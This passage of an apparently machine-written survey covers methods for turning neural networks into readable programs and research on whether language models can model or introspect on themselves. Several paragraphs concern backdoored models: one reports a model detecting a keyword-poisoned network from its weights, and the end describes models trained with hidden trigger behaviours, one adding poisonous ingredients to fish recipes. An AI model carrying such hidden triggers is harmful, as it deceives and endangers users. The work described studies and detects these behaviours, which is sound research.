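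MIPS then reads the hidden state as discrete variables. In the addition network, about 10,000 recorded states formed four tight clusters, the number of combinations two bits can have. MIPS tries every way of labelling the clusters with pairs of bits and keeps the labelling that gives the shortest program. Here, the bits were the output digit and the carry. Other networks store whole numbers as evenly spaced points. If the recorded values are 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, every gap is a multiple of 1.5, so MIPS can read them as 1, 2, 4 and 5, each multiplied by 1.5 with 0.2 added.

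Once the states are discrete, lookup tables can describe *f* and *g* completely. MIPS searches for short formulas that reproduce these tables and puts the formulas in a Python loop. For binary addition, the formulas set the output digit to 1 if exactly one or all three of the carry and the two input digits are 1, and set the new carry to 1 if at least two of them are. This is how people add on paper. Michaud and colleagues used a verification tool to prove that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly.

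MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, counting a task as solved only if the program was right every time. GPT-4 Turbo, which had to write a program from examples, solved 30. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 did not, including binary addition and three based on Newton's laws, and GPT-4 solved 11 that MIPS did not. The comparison favours MIPS in one respect, because GPT-4 saw a pair of ten-number lists for each task and had three attempts, while MIPS's networks trained on batches of 4,096 examples for at least 10,000 steps.

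Michaud and colleagues left out any task that their networks could not learn perfectly, so in the 30 unsolved tasks the network had the right answer but MIPS could not translate it. Some networks, such as the one that subtracted the absolute values of two numbers, had hidden states that were too noisy or distorted. This put a few wrong numbers in the lookup table and kept MIPS from finding a formula. Other networks, such as the one that found the most frequent number so far, used continuous quantities instead of discrete states. MIPS also failed on addition in bases 3 to 7.

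### Transformers built to be printed as code

Most language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to move information between positions in a text. Ordinary transformers mix many pieces of information in the same numbers. In 2023, Friedman and colleagues introduced Transformer Programs, a restricted kind of transformer that can be converted into Python code after training. In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) explain how Transformer Programs work and test them again.

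A Transformer Program keeps its information in separate, named variables. Each attention unit uses a matching rule to either copy a value from one position or add up the values from all matching positions. Other units act as lookup tables. Early in training, a unit can use a blend of several variables, which lets the training algorithm make small adjustments. The blend gradually narrows to a single variable, and the computer then writes out the choices as code.

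This last stage can destroy much of what the network has learned. In one case reported by Lee and colleagues, a network that was still blending variables got 90.50% of its additions completely right, but the program extracted from it at the same point in training got only 14.16% right. The best fully trained programs for sorting lists made no errors in sampled tests. The best one for addition got 75.12% of its individual outputs right but only 2.73% of its complete answers. Changes to the training raised the figure for complete answers to 76.30%.

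Printed code can help people find errors that a test misses. One program, which counts how often each number appears in a list, got every answer right in a sampled test but answered six when given seven copies of the number 4. The code shows that the program counts to seven correctly but has no answer label for seven, because seven was never a correct answer in the training examples. Lee and colleagues added examples with larger counts and trained five new networks, which got all 335,922 possible inputs of up to seven items right.

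A harder task was to list numbers by how often they appear. For 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the answer should be 4, 3, 1, but the program gave 4, 4, 1. Its code counted the 4s correctly, but the program still uses ordinary trained weights to make the final choice between answers. These weights turned the count into a penalty of 8.584 for the answer 3 and only 1.445 for the answer 4. Lee and colleagues could explain this mistake, but they could not work out a general ranking method from the code.

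Zhang and colleagues used a similar design, the Discrete Transformer, for their experiment with the spring. Its attention units can only fetch numbers, and its arithmetic units usually work on two numbers at a time, so a search program can find a formula for each unit separately. For deciding whether two bits differ, the simplified result was *x*ₜ + *x*ₜ₋₁ − 2*x*ₜ*x*ₜ₋₁, which is 1 when they differ and 0 otherwise. The extracted programs got every answer right on 20 of 24 tasks with whole numbers, compared with 21 for MIPS. They also handled five tasks with continuous quantities, which MIPS cannot do. The researchers left out tasks whose rules their formulas could not express, so these figures do not show how often the method would work on an arbitrary task.

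### Translating ordinary transformers

Most networks that people might want to translate into programs were not built to be translated. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) worked with small transformers of the same general design as GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. RASP is a family of programming languages whose operations correspond to those in a transformer.

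The method begins with a literal translation, in which every path that information can take through the network gets its own variable. The translation is exact if one of the network's internal scaling operations can be replaced by a simpler one, but the program grows exponentially with the number of layers. For networks trained to find the most frequent character in a string, the program had 56 lines with one layer and 16,201,616 lines with four.

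The method then removes parts of the program and checks whether the output still matches the network's. It also tries to replace tables of numbers with simple rules such as "the same character" or "the previous position". Both programs for finding the most frequent character shrank to three lines, which count the characters and choose the one with the highest count. For a network that copies strings without repeated characters, the method found a slightly longer program, which records the character before each position. After writing "a", the program finds the position that has "a" before it and writes the character there.

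Huang and colleagues trained the networks on strings of fewer than 50 characters and tested them on strings of 51 to 150. On eight of the 11 algorithmic tasks, some networks could handle the longer strings, and the method could translate these networks into programs. On the other three, no network could, and the translation failed. The pattern was weaker for a set of artificial languages, such as correctly nested brackets. Networks could handle longer strings in 14 of these languages, and the method translated networks for nine of them. It translated none for the other three languages. Networks that have learned a general rule seem to be much easier to turn into code, which would make extraction least useful for networks that rely on many special cases.

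The researchers counted a translation as successful if the program matched the network on at least 90% of inputs, so a successful program may not reproduce its network exactly. But they made each program by removing parts of the network's own computation, so it is more likely to describe the network's algorithm than a decision tree fitted to the network's answers.

### Networks with few connections

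In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make the network itself easier to follow. They trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then looked for the smallest circuit, or part of the network, that could do it. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted code equally well.

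One task was to close quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. The circuit for this task has nine connections. One unit detects an opening quotation mark, another detects whether it is single or double, and an attention unit carries this information to the end of the text. When the researchers fixed everything outside a circuit at its average value, the network could still do the task. When they removed only the circuit, performance fell sharply.

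Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over the whole text, so a very long list should dilute the signal and make the network close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. Gao and colleagues tested this prediction and found that the network did make this mistake, as did ordinary networks of similar ability. Correctly predicting a network's errors on new inputs is good evidence that a description is faithful, even though these circuits are diagrams and not programs that can replace the network.

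The researchers worked out three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights in weight-sparse networks can be explained one at a time, a far larger fraction than in ordinary networks. But sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues expect that sparse networks will never match the most capable models.

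### Why large networks may resist translation

One argument for keeping the ambitions of this work modest is that a large network is far bigger than any account of it that a person could follow, and it makes use of its size. A few strong connections largely determine the result, and many progressively weaker ones adjust it. Researchers have worked out how an image-recognition network detects curves. To explain how it tells dogs from cats, they would have to build up from curves to fur and noses, and each step would leave out many weak influences. Their account might label the main parts sensibly. But if they used it to swap the network's internal representations of dogs and cats, the swap would probably be unreliable, because information missing from the account would still affect the output.

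This matters most for safety. An analyst may find the largest and most obvious mechanisms, including some harmful ones, but cannot promise that the rest of the network is harmless. On this view, it would be better to start with an argument for why a system should be safe and use interpretability to check the details that argument depends on.

Goworek and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the weights of two small language models, one of which they had trained to produce gibberish whenever it saw a certain keyword. Astra had to find the poisoned model by reading the weights, without running any code. It succeeded in all ten runs when the model had been poisoned throughout training, and in seven of ten when it had been poisoned at the end. It did not identify the keyword in any run.

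The best reply comes from sparse networks, because training can concentrate a computation in a few connections instead of spreading it over many weak ones. When Gao and colleagues fixed or removed parts of the network, they found that little outside the circuit was needed for the task, which also addresses the worry about leaks. To apply this to an existing network, they trained a sparse network alongside an ordinary one, with connections that translate between their internal states. When they changed the sparse network's representation of the quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary network, the ordinary network became much more likely to choose the other mark. A second test, on punctuation at the end of a line, had a weaker effect.

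Huang and colleagues offer a further reply, because almost all of the 16 million lines in their largest example turned out to be unnecessary. But that result depends on the 90% threshold. The faint influences that worry the sceptics could account for the remaining 10%, and the pruning would discard them. Huang and colleagues doubt that a simple program could express a whole language model, though the model might contain short programs for particular tasks. Gao and colleagues also accept that capable models may do complex things in ways that have no simple description. So the reply works for small networks and for selected behaviours of larger ones, but nobody has yet shown that it works for a whole large network.

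The difficulty may lie partly in the tasks, because where nobody knows a short algorithm, there may be no short program for an extraction method to find. Some evidence for this comes from work in the opposite direction, in which language models turn programs into networks. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) had language models write code that set the weights of transformers, without any training. Claude Opus 5.5 produced networks that got every test answer right on 13 tasks such as sorting and multiplication, and half of the smallest perfect networks had 166 weights or fewer. Given a description of at most 200 words, a fresh session of the same model could rebuild a network that was just as accurate. To judge whether a text is positive or negative, Opus wrote a much larger network that looks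 for 1,515 word patterns and reverses positive ones after a word such as "not". That network did respectably, but the one Opus wrote to recognise paraphrases did worse than always giving the most common answer. Goworek and colleagues found that networks Astra wrote to recognise handwritten digits were right about 50% of the time, compared with 97% for a trained network of the same shape.

### The largest networks translated so far

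The largest network with an exact translation in these studies is the one that Astra wrote to play Breakout. It has 20,486 weights, 815 of them nonzero. Goworek and colleagues report that the two Python translations had an average score of 502.9 over 1,000 games, the same as the network's. The translations show that two of the network's units track which way the ball is moving and four predict where it will land, while nothing in the network responds to the bricks. The same method also reproduced three weaker networks, including their mistakes. But all of these networks began as a language model's explicit plan, unlike trained networks.

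No one in these studies translated even a small general-purpose language model in full. Among networks trained in the ordinary way, the transformers that Huang and colleagues translated had up to four layers. They tried widths from 16 to 256. With the usual proportions, a four-layer transformer would have roughly 12,000 weights in its layers at width 16 and 3 million at width 256. Each transformer had learned a single artificial task, and its program had to match it only 90% of the time. The recurrent networks translated with MIPS had at most 81 numbers in their hidden state. Gao and colleagues worked with sparse transformers of up to tens of millions of nonzero weights, but explained only a few small circuits in them.

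## What a program about oneself can contain

The extraction route depends on an outside analyst who can read a network's weights. In the introspective route, the system has to write the program, and premise 2 requires the program to cover what the system knows about itself. "Knowledge about itself" can mean at least four things, and a system can have one without the others.

| What the program contains | Example from the room with the key | How to test it |
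|---|---|---|
| A model of the agent's body | Each step moves it by one square | Make a movement and compare the result with the prediction |
| A prediction of its behaviour | It will fetch the key before it goes to the door | Compare the prediction with what the agent then does |
| An account of its computation | It goes left because one of its internal units registers that it has no key | Change that unit and see whether the behaviour changes as the account implies |
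| Its own source text | The file that runs the agent | Compare the two texts character by character |

A copied file would pass the last test even if nobody could tell from it what the agent was going to do.

### A robot that modelled its own body

In 2006, Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson at Cornell University described a four-legged robot that could work out the shape of its own body. It had eight motorised joints, a sensor for the angle of each joint and two sensors for the tilt of its main body. Its software did not know how the parts fitted together, and found out in a cycle:

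1. The robot makes a random movement and records how its body tilts.
2. The software builds 15 candidate simulations of the body that might explain the records.
3. It searches for the movement on which the candidates disagree most. The robot makes that movement, and the software returns to step 2 with the new record.

After 16 cycles, the software kept the most accurate candidate and used it to search for a way of walking. The robot chose its test movements only for the information they would provide, whereas WorldCoder mainly tests its program while pursuing a reward.

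With movements chosen this way, the software found the correct arrangement of parts in 13 of 30 runs. It succeeded 8 times when the movements in step 3 were random, and 7 times when it made all the random movements before building any models. The robot could not check whether its model was correct, but the candidates tended to disagree more when they were wrong (a correlation of 0.425). The researchers therefore took the model from the run with the most agreement and used it to plan 30 gaits. These generally carried the real robot forward, though not exactly as far as the model predicted.

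The researchers then removed the lower part of one leg. The software kept the arrangement it had found and re-estimated only the sizes of the parts. Its estimate of the damaged leg's length was off by 2.2 cm on average, compared with 4.6 and 5.6 cm for the two methods that used random movements. The robot then found a new gait in simulation and walked with it. Finding a gait by trial and error on the real robot would have taken hundreds or thousands of attempts.

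Bongard and his colleagues used an explicit simulation as the self-model instead of a neural network, partly because people could look at the simulation and see whether it was right. The software had fitted the simulation only to records of tilt, but the simulation could also predict how far a movement would carry the robot, which a network trained only to predict tilt could not have done.

People supplied the simulator and the range of possible bodies, and the self-model contained nothing about the software that chose the movements. A damaged robot may not need to repair its self-model. Other researchers later had a six-legged robot avoid movements whose real results differed from those in the self-model. The robot never identified the damaged part, but it found good new gaits after 25 tests and about 20 minutes, and did consistently better than the 2006 method.

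### Rules about the world and about other rules

In *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues (2013) describe AERA, a system that stores what it learns about the world and about its own operation in the same form. Its knowledge consists of many small executable rules that each link a cause, such as "the agent tries the door", to an effect, such as "the door opens". When the cause occurs, AERA uses the rule to predict the effect. It plans with the same rules by running them backwards, so if the effect is a goal, the cause becomes a goal too.

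A fixed program, the executive, runs the rules. Each time a rule makes a prediction, the executive records the rule, what triggered it and what it predicted. A second record shows whether the prediction came true. These records enter AERA's memory alongside its sensor data, and AERA can learn from both in the same way. If the door rule fails because the agent has no key, AERA can write a second rule that links "the agent has no key" to "the door rule fails". This second rule stops the door rule from predicting success. The condition `and has_key` in `step` has the same effect, but AERA's second rule is explicitly about another of its own rules.

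This gives AERA a limited account of its own computation. The account is faithful because the executive that runs each rule also writes the record. AERA's knowledge consists of rules from the start, so nobody has to translate it from weights. However, AERA cannot rewrite the executive, and the designers also prevented it from changing its basic motivations so that it could not remove their constraints.

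To test AERA, Nivel and colleagues had a system called S1 watch two people hold interviews in a simulated video conference. S1 received their words, the pitch of their voices and the positions of their heads and hands. It started with a few top-level goals, such as getting the interviewer to say "thank you", and basic rules about what its commands would do. In the simpler experiment, the interviewer asked the interviewee to put coloured cubes and spheres in different places. S1 watched for about 2.5 minutes, or 17 turns of conversation, and could then take either role. In the other experiment, the two people used a vocabulary of 100 words to discuss how to recycle objects such as bottles and cans. S1 watched them for about 20 hours, or 8,000 turns.

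Nivel and colleagues found no errors in the recorded conversations that followed either experiment, but the two people were developers of the system and kept to types of behaviour agreed in advance. S1 also kept observing until it could predict all the main kinds of event, so it began to talk only when it was likely to do well. A more striking result came when a human interviewee deliberately took too long to answer. S1 had observed interviewers interrupt near the end of the allotted time, but had never observed such slow answers early in an interview. It predicted that it would miss its deadline, and interrupted.

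S1 also learned when its own rules applied. For example, it learned that its rule for moving a hand also applied to an object, but only after the hand had grabbed it. AERA can also record its workload, including how late it is running and how many tasks it has dropped. A second copy of AERA could use these records to make the first one postpone less urgent goals. Nivel and colleagues implemented this kind of self-modelling but did not use it in S1, so the interviews provide no evidence that it works.

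### Programs that print themselves

A program can hold its own source text without explaining anything about itself. These two lines of Python print themselves exactly:

```python
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The string `s` contains the text of both lines, with `%r` in place of the string itself. The second line inserts the string there, in quotation marks, and turns the doubled percent sign into a single one. The program thus uses the string both as a template and as the text that fills it. Programmers call such a program a quine.

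We could add the 311 weights of the network for the room to this program and to its string, and it would print them too. The program would then contain a complete copy of them, but we would know no more than before about what any of them does.

A theorem published by the logician Stephen Kleene in 1938 shows that this is not a peculiarity of Python. Let *f* be any procedure that takes the text of a program and always returns the text of another. Then there is a program *e* for which

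φₑ ≃ φ_*f*(*e*)

Here φₑ is the function that program *e* computes, and ≃ means that the two programs give the same result for every input. So *e* behaves like the program that *f* produces from *e*'s text. For example, *e* prints its own text if *f* turns a text into a program that prints it, and outputs its own length if *f* turns a text into a program that counts its characters.

*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) applies the theorem to a procedure that simulates a program for a limited number of steps. This gives a program that simulates itself. Without the limit, the simulation would contain a simulation of itself, which would contain another, and the program would never finish.

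An agent that holds its own file, weights included, can predict its behaviour by running a copy of itself in an imaginary situation. In the room with the key, a copy placed on square 3 without the key might walk left. If the agent doesn't act at random, it will do the same in that situation. But the agent learns no more about why it walks left than an observer could learn by watching.

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang likewise distinguish a description of a system's structure from a model of how it processes inputs and makes errors. They think current language models, including some trained to describe themselves, have only "quasi-introspection". They base this on how the models are built and on earlier experiments, and note that it does not follow from Kleene's theorem alone.

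### Networks that recite their own source

*Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) gives a modern example of a network that holds a text about itself but cannot use it. A language model normally cannot read its own weights, so Hintze's networks reproduce through a 1,791-byte Python program called a genome. The genome builds a transformer with about 1.2 million weights and trains it to recite the genome after the phrase "Let there be life!" Other software then prompts the trained network with this phrase and runs whatever it recites as the next network's genome.

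In three successive generations, 14, 15 and 14 of 20 recitations were exact copies. Every error in the others was fatal. One network, for example, wrote `ox.tering.model` instead of the file name `offspring.model`, so the software could not find the new network.

Reciting the genome requires very little of a network. In a long line of descendants that Hintze selected for accurate and efficient copying, the network lost its attention layer but could still copy, because it only had to store which character belonged at each position. Another genome included 100 facts as comments, such as "Capital of France? Paris". A network trained only to recite this genome copied all 100 lines but could not answer any of the questions. It answered all of them once the training also covered each fact separately.

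The genome contains instructions for building a network that can learn the weights, but not the weights themselves. In a larger model, this leaves out most of what the model has learned. Hintze trained Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with 600 million weights, to produce a genome, then used text from this parent to train a child that started with random weights. After about 2 billion tokens, the child usually produced a working genome. But on standard tests of knowledge and skill, it beat random guessing by only about a third as much as its parent did.

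### Agents that edit the code around their weights

Some AI agents can read and rewrite their own source code, but this gives them only partial knowledge of themselves. The code they edit surrounds a neural network and does not contain what that network has learned.

In an early example, *Self-Programming Artificial Intelligence Using Code-Generating Language Models*, Sheng and Padmanabhan (2022) trained a network to modify the few lines of code that set its dimensions. It learned from pairs of such programs, where the second was the first with one random change. The network then received its own code and wrote eight variants. The researchers' software briefly trained a network from each variant and kept the code that gave the lowest error, unless the original did better. A typical edit widened a layer from 1,024 units to 1,331.

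The new network started with fresh weights, so it had to learn everything again. The old network had not learned which edits would help, because the examples contained random changes. Edits were chosen by testing, so one could succeed even if the network did not understand its own design.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a more capable agent, which consists of an existing language model, whose weights stay fixed, and Python code that provides its tools and working methods. The system is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical system that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests its changes instead. In each round, an agent studies the records of its own attempts at programming problems, proposes an improvement and adds it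 to its code. If the modified agent still runs and can edit code, it joins an archive of possible parents for later rounds. The system favours parents with high scores and few descendants, but it can choose any agent in the archive, since a change that seems unhelpful now may lead to a better one later.

Over 80 rounds, the agent's success rate rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software problems used to test Meta's model, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages. The changes to its code included better tools for editing files and better ways to handle long texts. People can read these changes, and each one records a lesson the agent learned from its failures. The changes also helped other language models, which suggests that the improvement was in the code.

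But this code doesn't show how the language model inside the agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench, generates its output. The researchers imagine later agents might also rewrite the scripts that train their models, though they did not try this. Such scripts would show how a model learns but, like Hintze's genomes, would not show what it has learned.

Other projects let the agent edit more of the surrounding code. In *Hyperagents* (2026), the procedure that generates improvements is part of the program the agent can change. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which improves its own tools while it works on a software problem.

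A program can also change weights directly without any account of what they do. In another of Hintze's experiments, each network produced a program that copied the network's weights with small random changes. The program also contained a table of moves for a game in which the player catches small falling blocks and avoids large ones. In up to 5,000 generations, the working networks' average score rose only from 50% to between 57% and 60%. In an earlier experiment, the table was part of the genome, and the network had learned to vary the table's 64 letters while copying the rest of the genome accurately. That version reached a perfect score in 107 steps. The two experiments also selected networks in different ways, but Hintze attributes the later experiment's failure to the random changes, which usually broke the copying program before they could improve the table.

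### Two limits on self-prediction

Access to all its code would still not let an agent predict itself in every case. Suppose the agent in the room can ask a program called `predict` what it is about to do, and chooses its next move with this function:

```python
def choose():
    if predict(choose) == "left":
        return "right"
    return "left"
```

The agent goes right if the prediction is "left" and goes left otherwise, so no version of `predict` can be correct. If `predict` tries to find the answer by running `choose`, the two functions call each other forever.

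An observer who sees the answer from `predict` can still predict the agent's move correctly every time if she keeps her prediction to herself. The agent can also predict its own move correctly in situations where it does not act against its prediction. It may also be able to give correct odds. Suppose it goes left with probability 1 − *p* whenever the predicted probability of going left is *p*. The prediction is then correct if *p* = 1 − *p*, which gives *p* = ½. The four lines above are a complete and readable account of how the agent chooses, so it can describe its computation correctly even though it cannot announce the resulting move in advance.

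The other limit is size. A self-model of *m* bits can distinguish at most 2*ᵐ* states, while a system of *n* bits can be in 2*ⁿ*. If *m* is smaller than *n*, some states must share a description. For example, a 12-bit system has 4,096 possible states and a 10-bit self-model has 1,024 possible descriptions, so each description covers four states on average. A self-model smaller than the system must therefore leave something out, unless the system is redundant enough for a shorter description to capture all of it.

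The self-printing program is redundant in this sense. It has 40 characters, but its 20-character string is enough to reconstruct it because the other half repeats the string. The network for the room is redundant in its behaviour. At 32 bits each, its 311 numbers take 9,952 bits, about three times as many as the text of `step`, which makes the same predictions. However, `step` is not enough to reconstruct the network's weights, because many sets of weights would work.

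A smaller self-model can therefore describe a system's behaviour completely but leave out the mechanism, or include only the details a task requires. The robot's simulation mispredicted some movements, probably in part because of friction, but was good enough for walking.

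## Training language models to describe themselves

AERA could describe part of its own computation because its executive recorded each time a rule ran. Language models have no such record, so a model's account of its own computation may be plausible but unrelated to what it did.

Researchers have therefore trained models to describe themselves and tested whether the descriptions depend on privileged access, a way of knowing about a system that only the system itself has. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which people can recognise in themselves without observing their own behaviour. If language models had no privileged access, there would be little reason to have a model write the program through introspection, because an outsider could write an equally good one from the model's behaviour.

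### Predicting their own answers

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, asked models about answers they had not yet given. For example, a model might see the words "Near the summits of Mount" and have to name the second character of the text it would write next. If it would write "Fuji", the right answer is "u". The model had to reply without first writing the continuation or any reasoning.

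The researchers fine-tuned each model on 30,000 questions of this kind, taking the correct answers from its own behaviour. They then trained a second model on the same number and mix of examples about the first. If the first model had only learned patterns from its examples, the second should predict it about as well as it predicts itself. If the first model does better, that suggests it uses something the examples do not contain. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions on kinds of task that were not in the training data.

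| Model whose behaviour they predict | Llama 3.1 70B's predictions | GPT-4o's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5 | 31.8 |
| GPT-4o | 36.6 | 49.4 |

Each model was more accurate about itself than the other model was, so the result cannot be due to one model being more capable. More data did not close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

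The models could also adjust their self-predictions when their behaviour changed. Binder and colleagues changed the self-predicting GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but gave it no new examples of self-prediction. On questions where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%.

Binder and colleagues suspect that the models simulate themselves, by working out an answer internally and then reading off the property they were asked about. Like an agent running a copy of itself, this gives a prediction without an explanation. It would also account for why the models fail to predict properties of long outputs, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write, since a model cannot compose a whole review internally before it replies.

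Another model can predict some of a model's behaviour just as well as the model itself can. Llama predicted with 74.5% accuracy whether a hint or a question such as "Are you sure?" would sway its answer, and GPT-4o predicted this about Llama with 76.5% accuracy.

### Reporting what drives a choice

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, asked models about the reasons for their choices. They had GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini choose on behalf of 100 characters, such as Macbeth buying a flat. The options in each kind of choice differed in five attributes, such as size and ceiling height. For each character, the researchers gave every attribute a random importance between −100 and 100. The character preferred the option with the higher score,

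score = *k*₁*x*₁ + *k*₂*x*₂ + … + *k*₅*x*₅

where *x* is the value of an attribute on a common scale and *k* is its importance. The models learned from 50 example choices per character and never saw the importances.

The researchers then estimated the importances from each model's new choices and, in separate conversations, asked the model to state them. The stated and estimated values had a correlation of 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. For the original models, which had not learned these preferences, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense cannot explain the result. Fine-tuning on correct reports for half the characters raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. It also helped with preferences that the researchers had not trained into the models, raising GPT-4o's correlation for 100 new characters from 0.46 to 0.71.

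These reports go further than Binder's predictions because they describe what produces a choice. They are also close to a program, since anyone could put the five numbers into the scoring rule and run it:

```python
def choose(flat_a, flat_b, importance):
    score_a = sum(k * x for k, x in zip(importance, flat_a))
    score_b = sum(k * x for k, x in zip(importance, flat_b))
    return "A" if score_a > score_b else "B"
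```

However, the researchers supplied the rule and the list of attributes, so the model only had to fill in the numbers. Plunkett and colleagues compared those numbers with the estimates but did not test how often a program using them would make the same choices as the model. They also leave open whether the models introspected, because learning to choose in a certain way may have also taught the models to describe themselves that way.

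### Privileged access or similarity

A model may predict itself well simply because no other model resembles it as closely. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tested this in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* with 21 open models, some of which differed only in their random initial weights.

One study measured each model's preference between a grammatical sentence and a nearly identical ungrammatical one in two ways. The direct measure was the difference between the log probabilities the model gave the two sentences. The other was the model's answer when asked which sentence was better. If a model has privileged access to its own preferences, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match the probabilities of a nearly identical model.

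The models did not do this. A model's answers matched the probabilities of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones, but had no further advantage in matching its own. Even within a single model, the correlation on grammar never exceeded 0.25. The researchers got the same result when they asked which word should come next, including in random strings of words with no right answer.

Song and colleagues' result does not directly contradict Binder's, because they tested models without training them to describe themselves, and Binder's models were also poor at this before training. But it exposes a gap in Binder's experiment. Llama and GPT-4o differ in many ways, and a model very similar to Llama might have predicted Llama as well as Llama did.

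Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, propose a stricter definition of introspection, under which a process counts only if it gives more reliable information about internal states than an outsider could get with the same computation or less. They asked models to judge their own temperature, a setting that controls how random their output is. A model could sometimes infer its temperature from the text it had written, but it was no better at judging its own temperature than at judging other models' temperatures.

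*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) found the same weakness in experiments where models predicted labels derived from their own internal activity. A simple classifier given only the input did as well as the models. Singh and colleagues also repeated an Anthropic experiment in which Claude models sometimes detected that researchers had added a concept to their internal activity. They used four open models and added cases where only the wording of the prompt suggested the concept. The models often reported tampering in these cases too, so they may only have detected that something was unusual.

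Singh and colleagues think privileged access is necessary for introspection but not sufficient. They compare introspection to reflection in programming. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a reflective program can also get descriptions of those values and act on them. A model that simulates its own answer has privileged access to that answer, but it need not represent anything about how it reached the answer.

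Researchers still disagree about whether language models have privileged access to their own behaviour. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that leading models have this access without special training. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) describes the question as debated and notes that its own results do not settle it for models without fine-tuning.

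### Explaining internal computations

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test so far of whether models can describe their own internals. The researchers fine-tuned models, which they call explainers, to answer three types of question about a target model. For each type, the researchers could obtain the correct answers without asking the target to describe itself.

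1. *What does an internal feature respond to?* A feature is a pattern of internal activity that tends to appear with a certain kind of text, such as the names of cities. The correct answers came from Neuronpedia, a public database in which language models had described features after seeing texts that activate them.
2. *What happens if part of the internal activity changes?* The researchers ran the target on a phrase such as "Paris is the capital of" and replaced part of its activity with the corresponding part from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer had to predict whether the answer would change, and to what.
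3. *Which part of the input matters?* The target answered a multiple-choice question that ended with a hint, such as "Hint: A". The explainer had to predict whether the answer would change without the hint, and to what. Running the target both ways gave the correct answer.

For the first type, the explainer received the feature itself, a list of numbers, in place of a word. The target model was Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers trained its explainers on many thousands of features from each layer and tested them on 1,550 others.

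The table gives two scores out of 100. The first is another language model's rating of how closely the explainer's description matched the one in the database. The second is for a task the explainers were not trained on, describing a complete internal state instead of a single feature. It is 100 times the correlation between the actual activity across a text and the activity predicted from the description.

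| Explainer of Llama 3.1 8B | Match with database | Complete internal states |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, an earlier version | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Description of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B without training, best of five attempts | 40.1 | 43.3 |

Llama explained itself better than Qwen or a much larger Llama model explained it, but the earlier version of Llama explained it just as well. When Gemma 2 9B was the target, a version of Gemma further trained to follow instructions scored 57.1 on matching the database, while Gemma 2 9B itself scored 43.5.

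All the explainers received the same numbers, so the target had no information the others lacked. It helped to have an internal code similar enough to the target's to make sense of those numbers. Li and colleagues draw much the same conclusion from their finding that explainers did better the more their internal activity resembled the target's. The 70B model scored only 12.6 on complete internal states until they gave it a layer already trained to convert the target's numbers into the model's own format.

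Similarity also made learning quicker. With 1,024 features per layer, or 0.8% of the training data, Llama reached 71 to 89% of its final scores, compared with 24 to 66% for Qwen.

For the other two types of question, the target was Qwen3 8B. After training, Qwen got 64.0% of the questions about changed activity completely right, compared with 54.1% for Llama. On the questions about hints, Qwen scored 83.4% and Llama 58.1%. Without training, Qwen scored 5.0% on changed activity and 8.9% on hints, where it seldom predicted a change. Llama was the only other model in these comparisons, so they do not show whether a model very similar to Qwen would have matched it.

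The feature descriptions used as correct answers were also imperfect. A person reviewed 100 of the explainer's descriptions that had received the lowest rating and attributed only about 27% of them to plain errors by the explainer. Poor descriptions in the database were a more common cause. A model trained on such answers also learns to describe itself only in terms that outside methods already use.

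The researchers trained a copy of the target model to give the explanations and left the target itself unchanged. This further complicates the introspective approach, because the model that gives the explanations is no longer quite the model it explains.

### Reports of hidden behaviour

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) cites earlier work in which models fine-tuned to make risky choices could describe this tendency when asked. Behaviour that appears only under a rare condition is harder for models to report. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) studied seven such cases in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*. One model switched to French when a certain marker appeared, and another added poisonous ingredients to fish recipes.

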